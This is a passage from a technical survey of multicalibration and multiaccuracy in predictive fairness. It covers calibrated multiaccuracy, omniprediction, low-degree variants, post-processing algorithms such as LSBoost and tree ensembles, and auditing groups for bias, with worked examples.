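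An *agnostic learner* is an algorithm that finds a correlated function whenever the family contains one, without assuming that any function in the family is perfect. A strong agnostic learner comes arbitrarily close to the best correlation in the family. A weak one guarantees only some positive correlation, and only when the best correlation in the family is high enough. Casacuberta and colleagues ask what correlation we can get from a multiaccurate predictor by replacing each predicted value v with a number k(v) between −1 and 1.

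The answer can be none. In a three-attribute version of the example, x1, x2 and x3 are independent and equally likely to be +1 or −1. The outcome occurs exactly when at least two of them are +1. The family contains every function of x1 and x2, and the predictor applies the same majority rule with the sign of x3 reversed.

| x1 and x2 | x3 | Share of population | True probability | Prediction | Residual |
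|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both +1 | Either | 1/4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Different | +1 | 1/4 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Different | −1 | 1/4 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Both −1 | Either | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The residuals cancel over x3 whenever x1 and x2 are fixed, so the predictor is exactly multiaccurate. But half of the people who receive a prediction of 1 have the outcome, as do half of those who receive 0, so the prediction carries no information about the outcome and every choice of k gives correlation zero. By contrast, guessing x1 is right 75% of the time, a correlation of 1/2.

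The theorem rules out only methods that use p(x) and ignore x. A method that also uses x can still extract useful information from the predictor. Multiaccuracy gives E[c(x)·(2p(x) − 1)] = E[c(x)·(2y − 1)] for every c in the family, so any c that correlates with the predictions correlates equally well with the outcomes. We could search the family for such a c, and in the example we would find x1.

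The failure can also occur without majority rules. Let f be a function in the family that is +1 for half the population and −1 for the rest, and let r be a ±1 function that is nearly uncorrelated with everything in the family. Suppose the true probability is 1/2 + (f + r)/4 and the prediction is 1/2 + (f − r)/4. The residual is r/2, so the predictor is nearly multiaccurate, and f has a correlation of about 1/2 with the outcomes. Yet about half the people at each predicted value have the outcome. Casacuberta and colleagues note that if one-way functions exist, a suitable r exists for any family of functions that small circuits can compute. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to invert, and their existence is a standard assumption in cryptography.

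### Why one half is the threshold

Multiaccuracy does help when the best function has correlation α above 1/2. Casacuberta and colleagues prove that 2p − 1 has correlation at least 2α − 1 with the outcomes, or at least 2α − 1 − 2τ when the predictor p is approximately multiaccurate.

The reason is easiest to see when all predictions and true probabilities are 0 or 1. A function whose correlation with the outcomes is 0.8 disagrees with them for 10% of people. By multiaccuracy, it has the same correlation with the predictions, so it also disagrees with those for 10% of people. The predictions can differ from the outcomes only where the function disagrees with one or the other, which is at most 20% of people, so their correlation with the outcomes is at least 0.6. At α = 1/2, the two sets of disagreements can each cover a separate quarter of the population, so the predictor may be wrong half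 the time, as in the majority example.

For predictions between 0 and 1, the proof uses the identity

2p\* − 1 = [p\*p − (1 − p\*)(1 − p)] + (p\* − p).

Multiplying both sides by c(x) and averaging turns the left side into the correlation α, and multiaccuracy makes the last term zero. Since c lies between −1 and 1, the bracket contributes at most a, the average of p\*p + (1 − p\*)(1 − p), so a is at least α. This a is the chance that an outcome drawn from p\* matches one drawn independently from p. The correlation of 2p − 1 with the outcomes is 2a − 1, so it is at least 2α − 1.

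This guarantee helps little with weak signals, which are common in practice. Boosting, the standard way to combine weak learners into a stronger one, doesn't remove the threshold. Casacuberta and colleagues prove, under cryptographic assumptions, that no general method can turn a learner that requires a correlation slightly above α into one that works at α.

### What calibration restores

If the predictor is also calibrated on the whole population, the threshold disappears. We can guess that the outcome will occur when p(x) is above 1/2 and that it won't when p(x) is below 1/2. Among people with prediction v, a fraction v have the outcome, so among them this guess has correlation |2v − 1| with the outcome. Over the whole population, the correlation is E[|2p(x) − 1|].

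Calibration alone doesn't make this number positive, because a constant prediction of 1/2 can be calibrated. Multiaccuracy rules that out when some c in the family has correlation α, since

α = E[c(x)·(2p(x) − 1)] ≤ E[|2p(x) − 1|].

The guesses therefore do at least as well as the best function in the family. If both requirements hold only to within τ, the loss is at most 4τ, so part of a signal with correlation 0.05 remains if τ is below 0.0125.

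In the majority example, recalibrating the predictor would give everyone 1/2, which violates multiaccuracy because 75% of people with x1 = +1 have the outcome. A predictor that outputs 1 when both visible attributes are +1, 0 when both are −1, and 1/2 otherwise is both calibrated and multiaccurate. It achieves a correlation of 1/2, the highest possible for any function of x1 and x2.

Casacuberta and colleagues found a similar pattern in complexity theory. If every function of moderate complexity disagrees with a given yes-or-no function on at least a fraction δ of inputs, Impagliazzo's hardcore lemma provides a weighted set of inputs on which simpler functions predict it little better than chance. The largest guaranteed size for this set is 2δ, because a function that is correct outside the set and no better than chance inside it errs on half the set. A multiaccurate predictor yields a set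 of size δ. Calibration plus a form of multiaccuracy that gives more weight to predictions near 1/2 yields the full 2δ, which earlier work had obtained from multicalibration with much more computation.

They conclude that calibrated multiaccuracy is usually the best trade-off of the three. It takes on the order of 1/β² calls to a weak learner that returns correlation β, the same as multiaccuracy, while multicalibration takes on the order of 1/(τ²β⁴). The argument is convincing for these two applications but less so for fairness, because predictor R satisfies calibrated multiaccuracy and is still wrong about members of A at both predictions.

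### One forecast for many users

Public forecasters issue one forecast to people who will use it for different decisions. *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses* (Gibbs and Tibshirani, 2025) points out that a single accuracy score doesn't capture this problem.

Suppose the forecast chance of rain is 0.4. A market trader can cover her stock for $2 or risk losing $10 if it rains. Her expected loss without the cover is $4, so she should cover it. A builder faces the same expected loss, but postponing his job would cost $6, so he should go ahead. A yes-or-no forecast designed for the trader would wrongly lead the builder to postpone.

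*Omnipredictors* introduced the *omnipredictor*, a single predictor that works for every loss function in some collection. Each user treats p(x) as the true probability and picks the action with the smallest expected loss. The user's average loss must be at most ε above that of the best rule in a comparison class C, which may differ between the trader and the builder. Each decision depends only on the prediction for that case. *Oracle Efficient Online Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (2023) notes that using one predictor is much more efficient than training a new model for each loss.

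Calibrated multiaccuracy is enough when the rules in C are yes-or-no functions. Dwork and colleagues give a short proof, which imagines replacing the real outcomes with outcomes drawn at random from the predictions:

1. The user's decisions depend only on p(x), so calibration makes their average loss the same on real and simulated outcomes.
2. On simulated outcomes p is the true probability, so these decisions do at least as well as any rule c.
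3. Multiaccuracy makes the average loss of c the same on simulated and real outcomes.

If losses lie between 0 and 1, the errors in steps 1 and 3 simply add up.

When a rule c can output many values, step 3 generally requires multiaccuracy on each set of people with the same c(x), which may be much harder to enforce than multiaccuracy on C. For squared and logistic loss, multiaccuracy on C is enough, because in a suitable form the loss changes by exactly −c(x) when the outcome changes from 0 to 1.

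Full multicalibration on C is enough for every convex loss that doesn't change too abruptly. It makes each c in C uncorrelated with the outcome within each level set of p, so replacing c by its average on each level set can't increase a convex loss. The averaged rule depends only on p(x), and calibration ensures that no such rule beats the user's own decisions.

A stronger guarantee, *swap omniprediction*, compares the predictor with a competitor that may choose a different rule in C for each predicted value. It is essentially equivalent to multicalibration, and predictor R fails it. Suppose a treatment costs 0.35 and an untreated case costs 1. A doctor who relies on R treats everyone with a prediction of 0.7 and no one with a prediction of 0.3, for an average cost of 0.325. No single rule in C does better, since treating everyone costs 0.35 and treating only A or only its complement costs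 0.425. But also treating the members of A with a prediction of 0.3 would cut the doctor's average cost to 0.3125, because their true probability is 0.4.

### Omniprediction without fairness

Until recently it was unclear whether ordinary omniprediction requires any accuracy on groups. *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* (Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues, 2026) proves that ordinary omniprediction doesn't even require predictions to have the right average on the whole population.

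The argument starts with a population in which half the people are certain to have the outcome, the other half are certain not to, and no rule in C predicts the outcome better than chance. Predicting 1/2 for everyone is then an omnipredictor for convex losses, up to a small error. Raising the prediction to 1 for everyone who will have the outcome, and leaving the rest at 1/2, gives another omnipredictor, because moving a prediction towards the truth never makes the resulting decision worse. But the new predictor's average prediction is 0.75, while the true average is 0.5.

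An auditor therefore can't conclude that a predictor is fair to groups, or even unbiased overall, just because it leads to good decisions across many losses. A stronger condition, *loss outcome indistinguishability*, does support that conclusion. It requires the gap in average loss between each rule and the user's decisions to be nearly the same on real and simulated outcomes. Casacuberta and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to a form of calibrated multiaccuracy, under mild conditions on the losses and the comparison class.

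The key step uses a neutral action, one whose loss doesn't depend on the outcome, such as predicting 1/2 under squared loss. If the difference in loss between this action and the user's decisions is the same on real and simulated outcomes, then the loss from the decisions is also the same on both. This gives the calibration part, and comparing the decisions with any other rule then gives the multiaccuracy part.

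### What already holds at degree two

Low-degree multicalibration addresses another weakness of multiaccuracy, which is that it allows overconfidence within groups. Within any group, the degree-two condition gives E[p²] = E[p·p\*]. Since 2p·p\* is never larger than p² + (p\*)², we get E[p²] ≤ E[(p\*)²]. The averages of p and p\* agree, so the predictions vary no more than the true probabilities do. In particular, if everyone in a group has the same true probability, they must all get the same prediction. Predictor R violates the variance bound in A, where its predictions have variance 0.04 and the true probabilities have variance 0.01.

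*Low-Degree Multicalibration* derives several other properties from the same condition:

- Within each group, predictions never have a negative covariance with outcomes. Under multiaccuracy they can, and the paper gives an example with covariance −1/12 for a predictor fitted by least squares or logistic regression.
- Among group members who have the outcome, the average prediction is at least the group's overall average prediction and at most the average true probability of those same members. The overconfident predictor P violates the upper limit, with 0.7 against 0.58.
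- When there are several possible outcomes, the predictions alone give the correct *confusion matrix* for labels drawn from them, meaning the rate at which each true outcome occurs together with each drawn label.
- The predictor's squared error is no larger than that of any function in the family. In the terms used above, omniprediction for squared loss needs only degree two.

The last property takes one line to prove. For any c in the family,

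E[(c − p\*)²] = E[(c − p)²] + 2·E[(c − p)(p − p\*)] + E[(p − p\*)²].

The middle term is zero because multiaccuracy makes the part with c vanish and the degree-two condition on the whole population makes the part with p vanish. The first term is never negative, so the error of p can't exceed the error of c.

Low-degree requirements are also less fragile than full calibration. Suppose half of a population always has the outcome and the other half never does. A constant prediction of 0.5 is calibrated, but changing it to 0.501 for the first half and 0.499 for the second raises the calibration error from 0 to almost 0.5, even though the new predictions are slightly better. Under a low-degree requirement, a small change in the predictions changes the error only slightly.

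### The savings with many classes

The savings are largest when each prediction is a list of l probabilities, one for each possible outcome, or class. Full multicalibration divides the space of these lists into small boxes, and the number of boxes grows exponentially with l. Degree-two multicalibration needs only averages weighted by individual probabilities.

Gopalan, Kim and colleagues bound the sample size for degree k by roughly l·(d + k)/α⁴, where l is the number of classes, α is the allowed error and d is the VC dimension, a measure of the family's complexity. Reaching the same guarantee through full multicalibration takes up to about d·(2kl/α)^(4(l+1)) samples. With three classes and α = 0.1, the powers of α alone contribute a factor of 10⁴ to the first bound and 10¹⁶ to the second.

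Both are upper bounds, so the comparison doesn't prove that full multicalibration needs that much data. Better algorithms have since lowered both bounds. Dwork and colleagues reduced the factor l in the low-degree bound to log l. For a finite family of |G| groups, they also reduced the full bound to log|G| + (1/α)^l, ignoring smaller factors, which is much lower than before but still exponential in l.

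The case for low-degree multicalibration is weaker with only two classes. The original bounds are proportional to 1/α⁴ for the low-degree version and 1/α⁸ for full multicalibration, a 256-fold difference at α = 0.25. However, the low-degree paper cites a slower algorithm that would reduce the bound for full multicalibration to about 1/α⁴ when no group is small.

A small experiment in the same paper suggests that the difference can matter even with two classes. The team fitted a neural network to census data and treated its outputs as the true probabilities, so they could measure overconfidence directly. They then corrected another network using a few thousand simulated people. Corrections for multiaccuracy and degree two both kept average errors within groups low on new data, but degree two left much less excess variance. The correction for full multicalibration quickly overfitted, and its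 errors on new data rose unless the team stopped it early.

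## How post-processing enforces multicalibration

Post-processing repairs a trained predictor by changing its outputs, without retraining it. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues gave the first such method for multicalibration in 2017. It finds a group in which some prediction is wrong on average, corrects that prediction for the group's members, and repeats. Correcting one group can spoil the calibration of another, but the process still ends because every correction reduces the average squared distance between the predictions and the true probabilities.

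### The correction loop

The algorithm uses the tolerance α, the minimum group size γ and the interval width λ from the 2017 definition. Here a slice is the set of a group's members whose current predictions fall in the same interval.

1. Start with a prediction of 1/2 for everyone, or with the outputs of a trained model.
2. Choose a group and an interval, and skip the slice if it contains less than a fraction αλ of the group.
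3. Estimate the average residual in the slice from people whose outcomes are known.
4. If the estimate is clearly different from zero, add it to every prediction in the slice. Then clip the results, which means replacing anything below 0 with 0 and anything above 1 with 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until no slice needs a correction.
6. Replace each prediction with the average prediction in its interval.

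In step 4, the algorithm always corrects a slice whose average residual exceeds α in absolute value and never corrects one whose average residual is below α/2 in absolute value. Between these thresholds it may do either, which allows for errors in estimating the average.

For the lender, the 100 minority applicants with a prediction of 0.6 form a slice. Since 80 of them repaid, the algorithm raises their predictions to 0.8. This leaves 200 applicants with a prediction of 0.6. Only half of them repaid, so predictions of 0.6 are now miscalibrated for the whole population, and a second correction lowers them to 0.5.

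### Why the loop stops

The proof tracks the mean squared error E[(p\*(x) − p(x))²]. Take a slice that makes up a share μ of the population and has average residual Δ. Adding Δ to a prediction changes that person's residual from r to r − Δ, so the squared residual falls by

r² − (r − Δ)² = 2rΔ − Δ².

The average of r over the slice is Δ, so the average fall is 2Δ² − Δ² = Δ². The population's mean squared error therefore falls by μΔ². In the lender's first correction, this is 0.1 × 0.2² = 0.004. Clipping never raises the error, because p\* lies between 0 and 1, and moving an out-of-range prediction to the nearer end of that range brings it closer to p\*.

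The algorithm has only an estimate of Δ. If the estimate is off by η, the same calculation gives a fall of μ(Δ² − η²). The 2017 algorithm corrects a slice only when Δ is at least α/2 in size, and it estimates Δ to within α/4, so the fall is at least

μ(α²/4 − α²/16) = 3μα²/16.

Every group makes up at least a fraction γ of the population, and the algorithm skips any slice that contains less than a fraction αλ of its group, so μ is at least αλγ. Each correction thus lowers the error by at least 3α³λγ/16. A predictor that starts at 1/2 has a mean squared error of at most 1/4, and the error can't fall below zero. The loop therefore makes at most 4/(3α³λγ) corrections, which is on the order of 1/(α⁴γ) when λ = α.

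With all three parameters at 0.1, the limit is about 133,000 corrections, which assumes the worst case, where every correction applies to the smallest permitted slice. The limit for multiaccuracy is about 1,300, because each correction adjusts an entire group. Neither limit depends on the number of groups, but more groups mean more slices to check between corrections, and large families of groups need a faster search than trying each group in turn.

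The algorithm rounds predictions only in step 6. Rounding moves each prediction by at most λ, which weakens the guarantee from α to α + λ and can raise the mean squared error by up to 2λ. Rounding after every correction would undermine the proof, because one correction may lower the error by as little as 3α³λγ/16, far less than rounding could add.

### The four-cell example, corrected

In the four-cell example, the true probability is 0.5 + 0.3·x1·x2 and everyone starts with a prediction of 0.5. Suppose the family contains the group x1 = +1, the group x2 = +1, their intersection and the whole population. Only the intersection fails at first. With exact averages, the corrections can run as follows:

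| Group corrected at 0.5 | Shift | Both +1 | Only x1 = +1 | Only x2 = +1 | Both −1 | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.09 |
| Intersection | +0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0675 |
| x1 = +1 | −0.3 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.045 |
| x2 = +1 | −0.3 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.0225 |
| Whole population | +0.3 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 |

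The correction to the intersection breaks calibration at 0.5 in the other three groups. The people who still receive 0.5 have true probabilities of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8, which average 0.4. In the group x1 = +1, the only people left at 0.5 have a true probability of 0.2. Correcting their predictions leaves another error to correct, and the process repeats until every prediction is right.

If post-processing reaches exact multicalibration on this family, it must end at the true probabilities. The indicator of each cell is a sum or difference of the four group indicators, so an exactly multicalibrated predictor is calibrated in every cell. Since everyone in a cell has the same true probability, the predictor must assign them that probability.

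The order of corrections affects whose predictions improve along the way. If the algorithm corrects the whole population straight after the intersection, it lowers the three remaining predictions from 0.5 to 0.4. The mean squared error falls from 0.0675 to 0.06, but people with both attributes at −1 have a true probability of 0.8, and their squared error rises from 0.09 to 0.16. Later corrections to the groups x1 = +1 and x2 = +1 and to the whole population fix this. If the family contained only the intersection and the whole population, the algorithm would stop at 0.4 and leave these people with less accurate predictions than they started with. Predictions for a group outside the family can therefore get worse even as the overall error falls.

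### Reusing the same data

The termination proof needs accurate estimates of the average residuals. This is straightforward for multiaccuracy because the groups are fixed before anyone looks at the data. A large enough sample has only a tiny chance of misrepresenting any one group, and the sum of these chances over all the groups is still small.

For multicalibration, the slices depend on the current predictions, which depend on earlier estimates from the same sample, so the algorithm may check exactly those sets on which the sample is misleading. Suppose every outcome is a fair coin toss, so that 0.5 is the right prediction for everyone. An analyst has a sample of 10,000 people and 2,500 groups, each a random half of the population. In the sample, the frequency of the outcome in each group is usually within a percentage point of 0.5. For every group, the analyst compares members with non-members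 and gives a point to each person on the side with the higher frequency. About 65% of the sampled people with above-average scores will have the outcome, because people with the outcome were slightly more likely to get a point in each comparison. Among new people with above-average scores, 50% will have it.

Drawing a fresh sample for every correction avoids the problem but requires a lot of data. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues instead limit how much the algorithm learns from its sample. For each slice it checks, the algorithm submits its current average prediction as a guess at the frequency. If the guess is close enough, the algorithm is told only that it passes. Otherwise, it receives an estimate of the frequency. Nearly all guesses pass, since each estimate leads to a correction and the number of corrections is limited.

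A mechanism with *differential privacy* uses random noise to produce these replies, which means that changing one person's record hardly changes the probability of any result. Differential privacy was originally meant to protect the people in a dataset, but it also prevents overfitting. If replacing a sampled person's record with a stranger's would have left the result much the same, the result can't be closely fitted to the sample.

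With α = λ = γ = 0.1, the smallest slice is a thousandth of the population. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the paper's upper bounds on the number of labelled people needed are about 10¹⁰ with a fresh sample for each correction and 10⁷ with the private mechanism. The upper bound would be about 10⁵ if the slices were known in advance.

The final predictor is also highly compressible, because it is a list of corrections, each consisting of a group, an interval and a shift. To predict for a new person, a program goes through the list and adds the shift whenever the person is in the group and the current prediction is in the interval. With a million groups, ten intervals and ten bits for the shift, each entry takes about 34 bits. The number of predictors with short descriptions is limited, so a sample that is large compared with the description is likely to give accurate estimates for all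 of them. This argument alone requires about as much data as using fresh samples does, so the private mechanism reduces the amount of data needed.

### Effect on accuracy

Unlike many fairness requirements, multicalibration mostly doesn't make a predictor less accurate, because each correction with a good enough estimate lowers the mean squared error relative to the true probabilities p\*. The lender can't observe this error directly, but it can observe the mean squared distance between predictions and outcomes. That distance is larger by a fixed amount, the average of p\*(1 − p\*), so a correction that lowers one lowers the other equally.

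Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also prove a guarantee that doesn't depend on where the loop starts. Let h be an existing model, and add to the family the groups of people to whom h gives the same prediction. If calibration on these groups is exact, the middle term in the expansion of squared error used for degree-two multicalibration is zero for h as well, which leaves

E[(h − p\*)²] = E[(p − p\*)²] + E[(h − p)²].

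When calibration is exact, post-processing reduces the mean squared error by the mean squared change in the predictions, E[(h − p)²]. The original model's error was therefore at least as large as that change. When calibration is approximate, the error falls by at least E[(h − p)²] − (4α + λ). For example, if the mean squared change is 0.09 and α = λ = 0.01, the error falls by at least 0.04.

The method extends to a collection of models, and the final predictor's mean squared error is less than 6α above that of the best model in the collection. Once α reaches about 0.04, this bound is no more useful than the error of at most 0.25 guaranteed by always predicting 1/2. The guarantee covers only squared error. Logarithmic loss, for example, becomes infinite if the method clips a prediction to 0 and the outcome then occurs.

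Small samples cause a further loss. If a slice of n sampled people already has correct predictions of 0.5, replacing them with the observed frequency adds 0.25/n to the slice's squared error on average. With 10,000 people in 1,000 equal slices, correcting every slice this way adds an error of 0.025. A correction is worthwhile only where the true residual is larger than the noise, which is about 0.16 with ten people in a slice. The tolerance and the minimum slice size therefore protect accuracy as well as making the loop stop.

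In a simulation in *Multicalibration Boosting*, Ye and Li (2026) predicted a numerical outcome for four demographic groups, dividing the predictions into up to four intervals. Using more groups and intervals improved calibration but could slightly raise the prediction error, especially when this split the data into many small slices. Stopping early limited the increase. The best stopping point came after nearly the same total adjustment regardless of step size, and it came later in larger samples. At that point, the corrected predictor was at least as accurate as the original, but ordinary boosting, which ignored calibration, was at least as accurate as the corrected predictor.

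### Larger steps

The 2017 loop corrects one slice at a time, but a single update can correct every slice of a group. Suppose the slices of a group have shares μ_v and average residuals Δ_v, and let ε = Σ_v μ_v|Δ_v| be the group's summed error. Shifting the predictions on each slice by its average residual lowers the mean squared error by Σ_v μ_vΔ_v². Because the shares add up to at most 1, this reduction is at least ε².

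*Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (Jin, Ngo and colleagues, 2025) uses this fact to connect multicalibration with ordinary loss minimisation. The fact also gives a short proof that the procedure terminates. If the error starts at no more than 1/4, every group's summed error falls below ε after at most 1/(4ε²) updates, which is 2,500 for ε = 0.01. The bound doesn't require a minimum group size because the summed error already gives small groups little weight.

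A correction can also follow any function h of a person's attributes, such as a parity, rather than group boundaries. Adding a multiple of h to the predictions on a level set can lower the average squared error there by up to E[h·r]²/E[h²], where r is the residual and both averages are over the level set. If h is uncorrelated with the residual, the reduction is zero.

*Multicalibration as Boosting for Regression* (Globus-Harris, Harrison and colleagues, 2023) turns this into a boosting algorithm called LSBoost. In each round, LSBoost divides people into level sets by their current prediction and runs an ordinary least-squares regression on each set. It then replaces the old predictions with the fitted values, rounded to a grid. In the four-cell example, a regression on the four group indicators fits all four cells at once, so one round replaces four corrections.

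The proof requires that the regression find the best function in its class exactly. Linear regression does this, but training a neural network generally doesn't. The class must also contain a·h + b whenever it contains h, for any constants a and b. The guarantee covers functions with h² at most some bound B, because multiplying a function by c multiplies its measured error by c².

LSBoost measures error by squaring the average of h(x)·(y − v) on each level set, where v is the predicted value, and adding up the squares weighted by the level sets' sizes. If this total is above α for some permitted h, the next round of regressions lowers the mean squared error by more than α/B. The algorithm stops when a round lowers it by less than half that amount, which happens within 2B/α rounds. For α = 0.01 and B = 1, that is at most 200 rounds. The weighted sum of the averages' absolute values, without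 the squaring, is then at most √α, or 0.1. The main proof assumes that averages over the whole population are known, and a separate argument extends the result to samples.

### Corrections as a repeated game

Dwork and colleagues use *no-regret learning*, the theory of repeated decisions against an unpredictable opponent, to explain the role of squared error as a measure of progress, which can otherwise seem arbitrary.

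Post-processing can be described as a separate game for each person. In every round, the predictor states a probability for each possible outcome, the opponent then assigns each outcome a loss between 0 and 1, and the predictor incurs the expected loss. If the predictor revises its probabilities using a no-regret rule, its average loss over T rounds is guaranteed to be at most ε higher than with any fixed set of probabilities.

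For multicalibration, the opponent is an auditor who chooses a test. The test takes a person, an outcome and the current prediction, and returns a number from 0 to 1. The predictor fails the test if the average result is more than ε higher on outcomes simulated from its predictions than on real outcomes. The test results serve as the losses, so if the predictor failed in all T rounds, its average loss would be more than ε higher than if it had always chosen the real outcomes. The no-regret guarantee rules this out, so there must be a round in which the predictor passes every test.

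Any no-regret rule works, and two are standard. Gradient descent subtracts a multiple of the loss from each probability, then moves the result back into the valid range. With two outcomes, this is the familiar shift and clip. *Multiplicative weights* shrinks each probability by a factor that depends on its loss, then rescales the probabilities so they add up to 1. To measure distance from the truth, the proof for gradient descent uses squared distance, and the proof for multiplicative weights uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

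The choice between gradient descent and multiplicative weights matters when there are many possible outcomes. With ℓ outcomes, gradient descent needs at most 2ℓ/ε² rounds, while multiplicative weights needs at most 2·ln(ℓ)/ε² if it starts from equal probabilities. For 1,000 outcomes, these bounds are 2,000/ε² and about 14/ε². But gradient descent is safer for repairing a poor model. If the model gives probability zero to something that can happen, the divergence is infinite, and multiplicative weights can't correct the error because multiplying zero by any factor leaves it at zero.

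The argument assumes that the auditor finds a successful test whenever one exists, and that every test has an opposite in the collection, so errors in either direction can be detected. It also assumes that the averages are known. In their concrete algorithm, Dwork and colleagues draw a fresh sample in each round.

### Doing without rounding

Unlike the 2017 loop, LSBoost rounds its predictions after the regressions in every iteration. This works because its grid is fine enough. With a spacing of 1/m, rounding moves a prediction by at most 1/(2m) and raises the mean squared error by at most 1/m. Setting m = 2B/α limits this increase to half of the reduction from the regressions.

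Rounding to a coarse grid discards information that some users need, while rounding to a fine one leaves few people at each value. Jin and colleagues avoid this tradeoff by training a collection of small decision trees on top of the original model. Each tree adds one of four numbers to the model's prediction, depending on whether the prediction is above some threshold and whether the person belongs to some group. Standard software chooses the trees to minimize the squared error of the corrected predictions. The method uses rounding only to measure the result.

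For a model with finitely many predictions, these trees can add any weighted sum of group indicators on each level set, so the method resembles the first round of LSBoost. The proof replaces the later rounds with an assumption, *loss saturation*, that running the whole procedure again on its own output would lower the squared error by at most a small amount s. If rounding adds c to the squared error, the summed multicalibration error of the rounded predictor is at most √(s + c). Otherwise, by the ε² argument, a second run could have lowered the error by more than s.

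The assumption can fail when the original model carries no information. Suppose it predicts 0.5 for everyone, the groups are x1 = +1 and x2 = +1, and the true probability is 0.5 + 0.2·x1 + 0.1·x2 + 0.1·x1·x2, with all four combinations equally common. In the first run, the threshold question can't separate anyone, so the trees can do no better than 0.5 + 0.2·x1 + 0.1·x2. This leaves residuals of ±0.1 and a squared error of 0.01. But each combination now receives a different prediction, so a second run could correct each one and remove the error. Here s = 0.01, and the bound of √0.01 = 0.1 exactly equals the summed error of the first run over the whole population, so the bound can't be improved in general.

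Jin and colleagues tested the assumption by running their procedure twice on six prediction tasks, including income, age and skin lesions. The second run lowered the squared error on test data in four tasks, by at most 0.0001, and raised it in the other two, by up to 0.002. This is encouraging but doesn't establish that s is small. The increases mean that the second run overfitted, and, as they note, the true s also includes any improvement the software failed to find, which a better optimiser might have found.

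### Where the corrections lead

LSBoost stops when no function in its regression class improves on the current prediction on any level set, which can happen while the predictor is still far from the truth. In the four-cell example, if the class contains only functions of the form a + b·x1 + c·x2, the best fit is 0.5 for everyone, so the algorithm makes no updates.

Globus-Harris and colleagues identify the condition that prevents this. On every set of people where the true probabilities predict better than any constant, some function in the class must also predict better than any constant. This condition holds if and only if every exactly multicalibrated predictor matches p\*. If it holds with a margin θ in squared error, LSBoost gets within 2θ of the lowest possible error in at most 2/θ² rounds. The condition is demanding because it applies to every subset of the population, including ones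 that are hard to describe.

Ye and Li describe the end point without assuming such a rich class. Their general algorithm searches for a function that correlates with the current residuals and takes a step along it. For squared error, they prove that the predictions converge to the point closest to p\* among all those reachable by adding such steps to the starting predictor. The limit has zero correlation error with each of the auditor's functions and with every sum of them. Including the sums adds little for a fixed list of group indicators but a great deal for small decision trees, because sums of many small trees can approximate complicated functions. The result extends to other smooth losses, with a different measure of closeness.

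The speed of post-processing depends on how well the search works. Ye and Li assume that each search finds a function with at least a fraction κ of the best correlation that any sum of the auditor's functions could achieve, after adjusting for the functions' size. For squared error, the best step along such a function removes at least a fraction κ² of the error that the method can still remove. With κ = 0.1, each round removes at least 1% of this error, so 459 rounds reduce it at least a hundredfold. For losses that are smooth but lack the curvature of squared error, the removable loss is guaranteed only to shrink in proportion to 1/B after B rounds.

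Even a perfect search over single slices can have a small κ. In the four-cell example, the first correction removes a quarter of the error, so κ² = 1/4. If the error is spread evenly over 1,000 separate slices, each correction removes a thousandth of the original error, so reducing it a hundredfold takes 990 rounds.

The theory also requires the total adjustment to converge. Clipping requires a further assumption because it can increase losses other than squared error. Ye and Li assume that clipping has no effect after finitely many rounds, which is milder than the assumption in earlier work that it never increases the loss. For finite samples, they assume that the auditor's functions, including those that depend on the current predictions, have bounded VC dimension. This assumption avoids the need for the private mechanism of 2017, but it may be hard to satisfy because repeated corrections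 can make the level sets more complicated.

Under these conditions, the algorithm stops after finitely many rounds, and the usual stopping rule is valid. Once the largest correlation it finds in the sample falls below α, the average residual in any group that the auditor's functions can represent is at most 2α/(κ√μ), where μ is the group's share of the population. For α = 0.01 and a group that makes up a quarter of the population, this bound is 0.08 if κ = 0.5 and 0.4 if κ = 0.1. An auditor can measure the correlation that the search found but cannot measure κ, because κ depends on what the search missed.

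## Finding a group on which predictions fail

*Auditing* means searching a family of groups for one on which the predictor is biased at some predicted value. Post-processing depends on this search, and so does any check of a predictor that somebody else trained. Auditing a few groups takes little more than a table, but auditing a rich family is as hard as a notoriously difficult problem in machine learning.

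### From a table to a search

With a short list of groups, an auditor computes the average residual in each slice and compares it with its standard error, the typical size of a chance error when the prediction is right. Here are three slices for the lender, with invented numbers in the last row:

| Slice | People | Share who repaid | Average residual | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority, prediction 0.6 | 100 | 0.8 | +0.2 | 0.049 |
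| Everyone else, prediction 0.6 | 200 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.035 |
| Minority, prediction 0.2 | 10 | 0.4 | +0.2 | 0.126 |

The residual in the first row is about four standard errors, which is strong evidence of bias. The same residual in the last row is weak evidence, because four or more of the ten people would repay about 12% of the time even if the prediction of 0.2 were right.

The work of checking every group grows in proportion to the number of groups. With 50 yes-or-no attributes, about 3.8 million groups specify at most four attribute values, and a computer can check them all. If a group may specify any number of values, there are 3⁵⁰ groups, or about 7 × 10²³, because each attribute can be required to be yes, required to be no, or ignored. An auditor then needs a method that doesn't check every group.

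### Learning from the residuals

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues turn the search into a prediction problem. Fix a value v, label each person in that level set with y − v, and label everyone else 0. The ±1 form of a group's indicator, h = 2g − 1, has this correlation with the labels:

2·E[g(x)·1{p(x) = v}·(y − v)] − E[1{p(x) = v}·(y − v)].

If the predictor is calibrated on the whole population, the second term is zero, and the correlation is twice the slice's weighted residual. So if a slice is biased, some function in the family correlates with the labels, and a weak agnostic learner finds one whenever the correlation is strong enough. The auditor runs the learner once for each value v, and again with the signs reversed to catch predictions that are too high.

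The correlation can be as small as 0.0002 when the average residual is 0.1 in a slice that holds a thousandth of the population.

The learner may return a function f that doesn't correspond to any group in the family. This doesn't matter for post-processing, because adding a suitable multiple of any function that correlates with the residuals improves the predictions. In the four-cell example, the group with both attributes +1 has correlation 0.15 with the residuals, but the learner might return x1·x2, which has correlation 0.3. Adding 0.3·x1·x2 to the predictions corrects all of them in one step.

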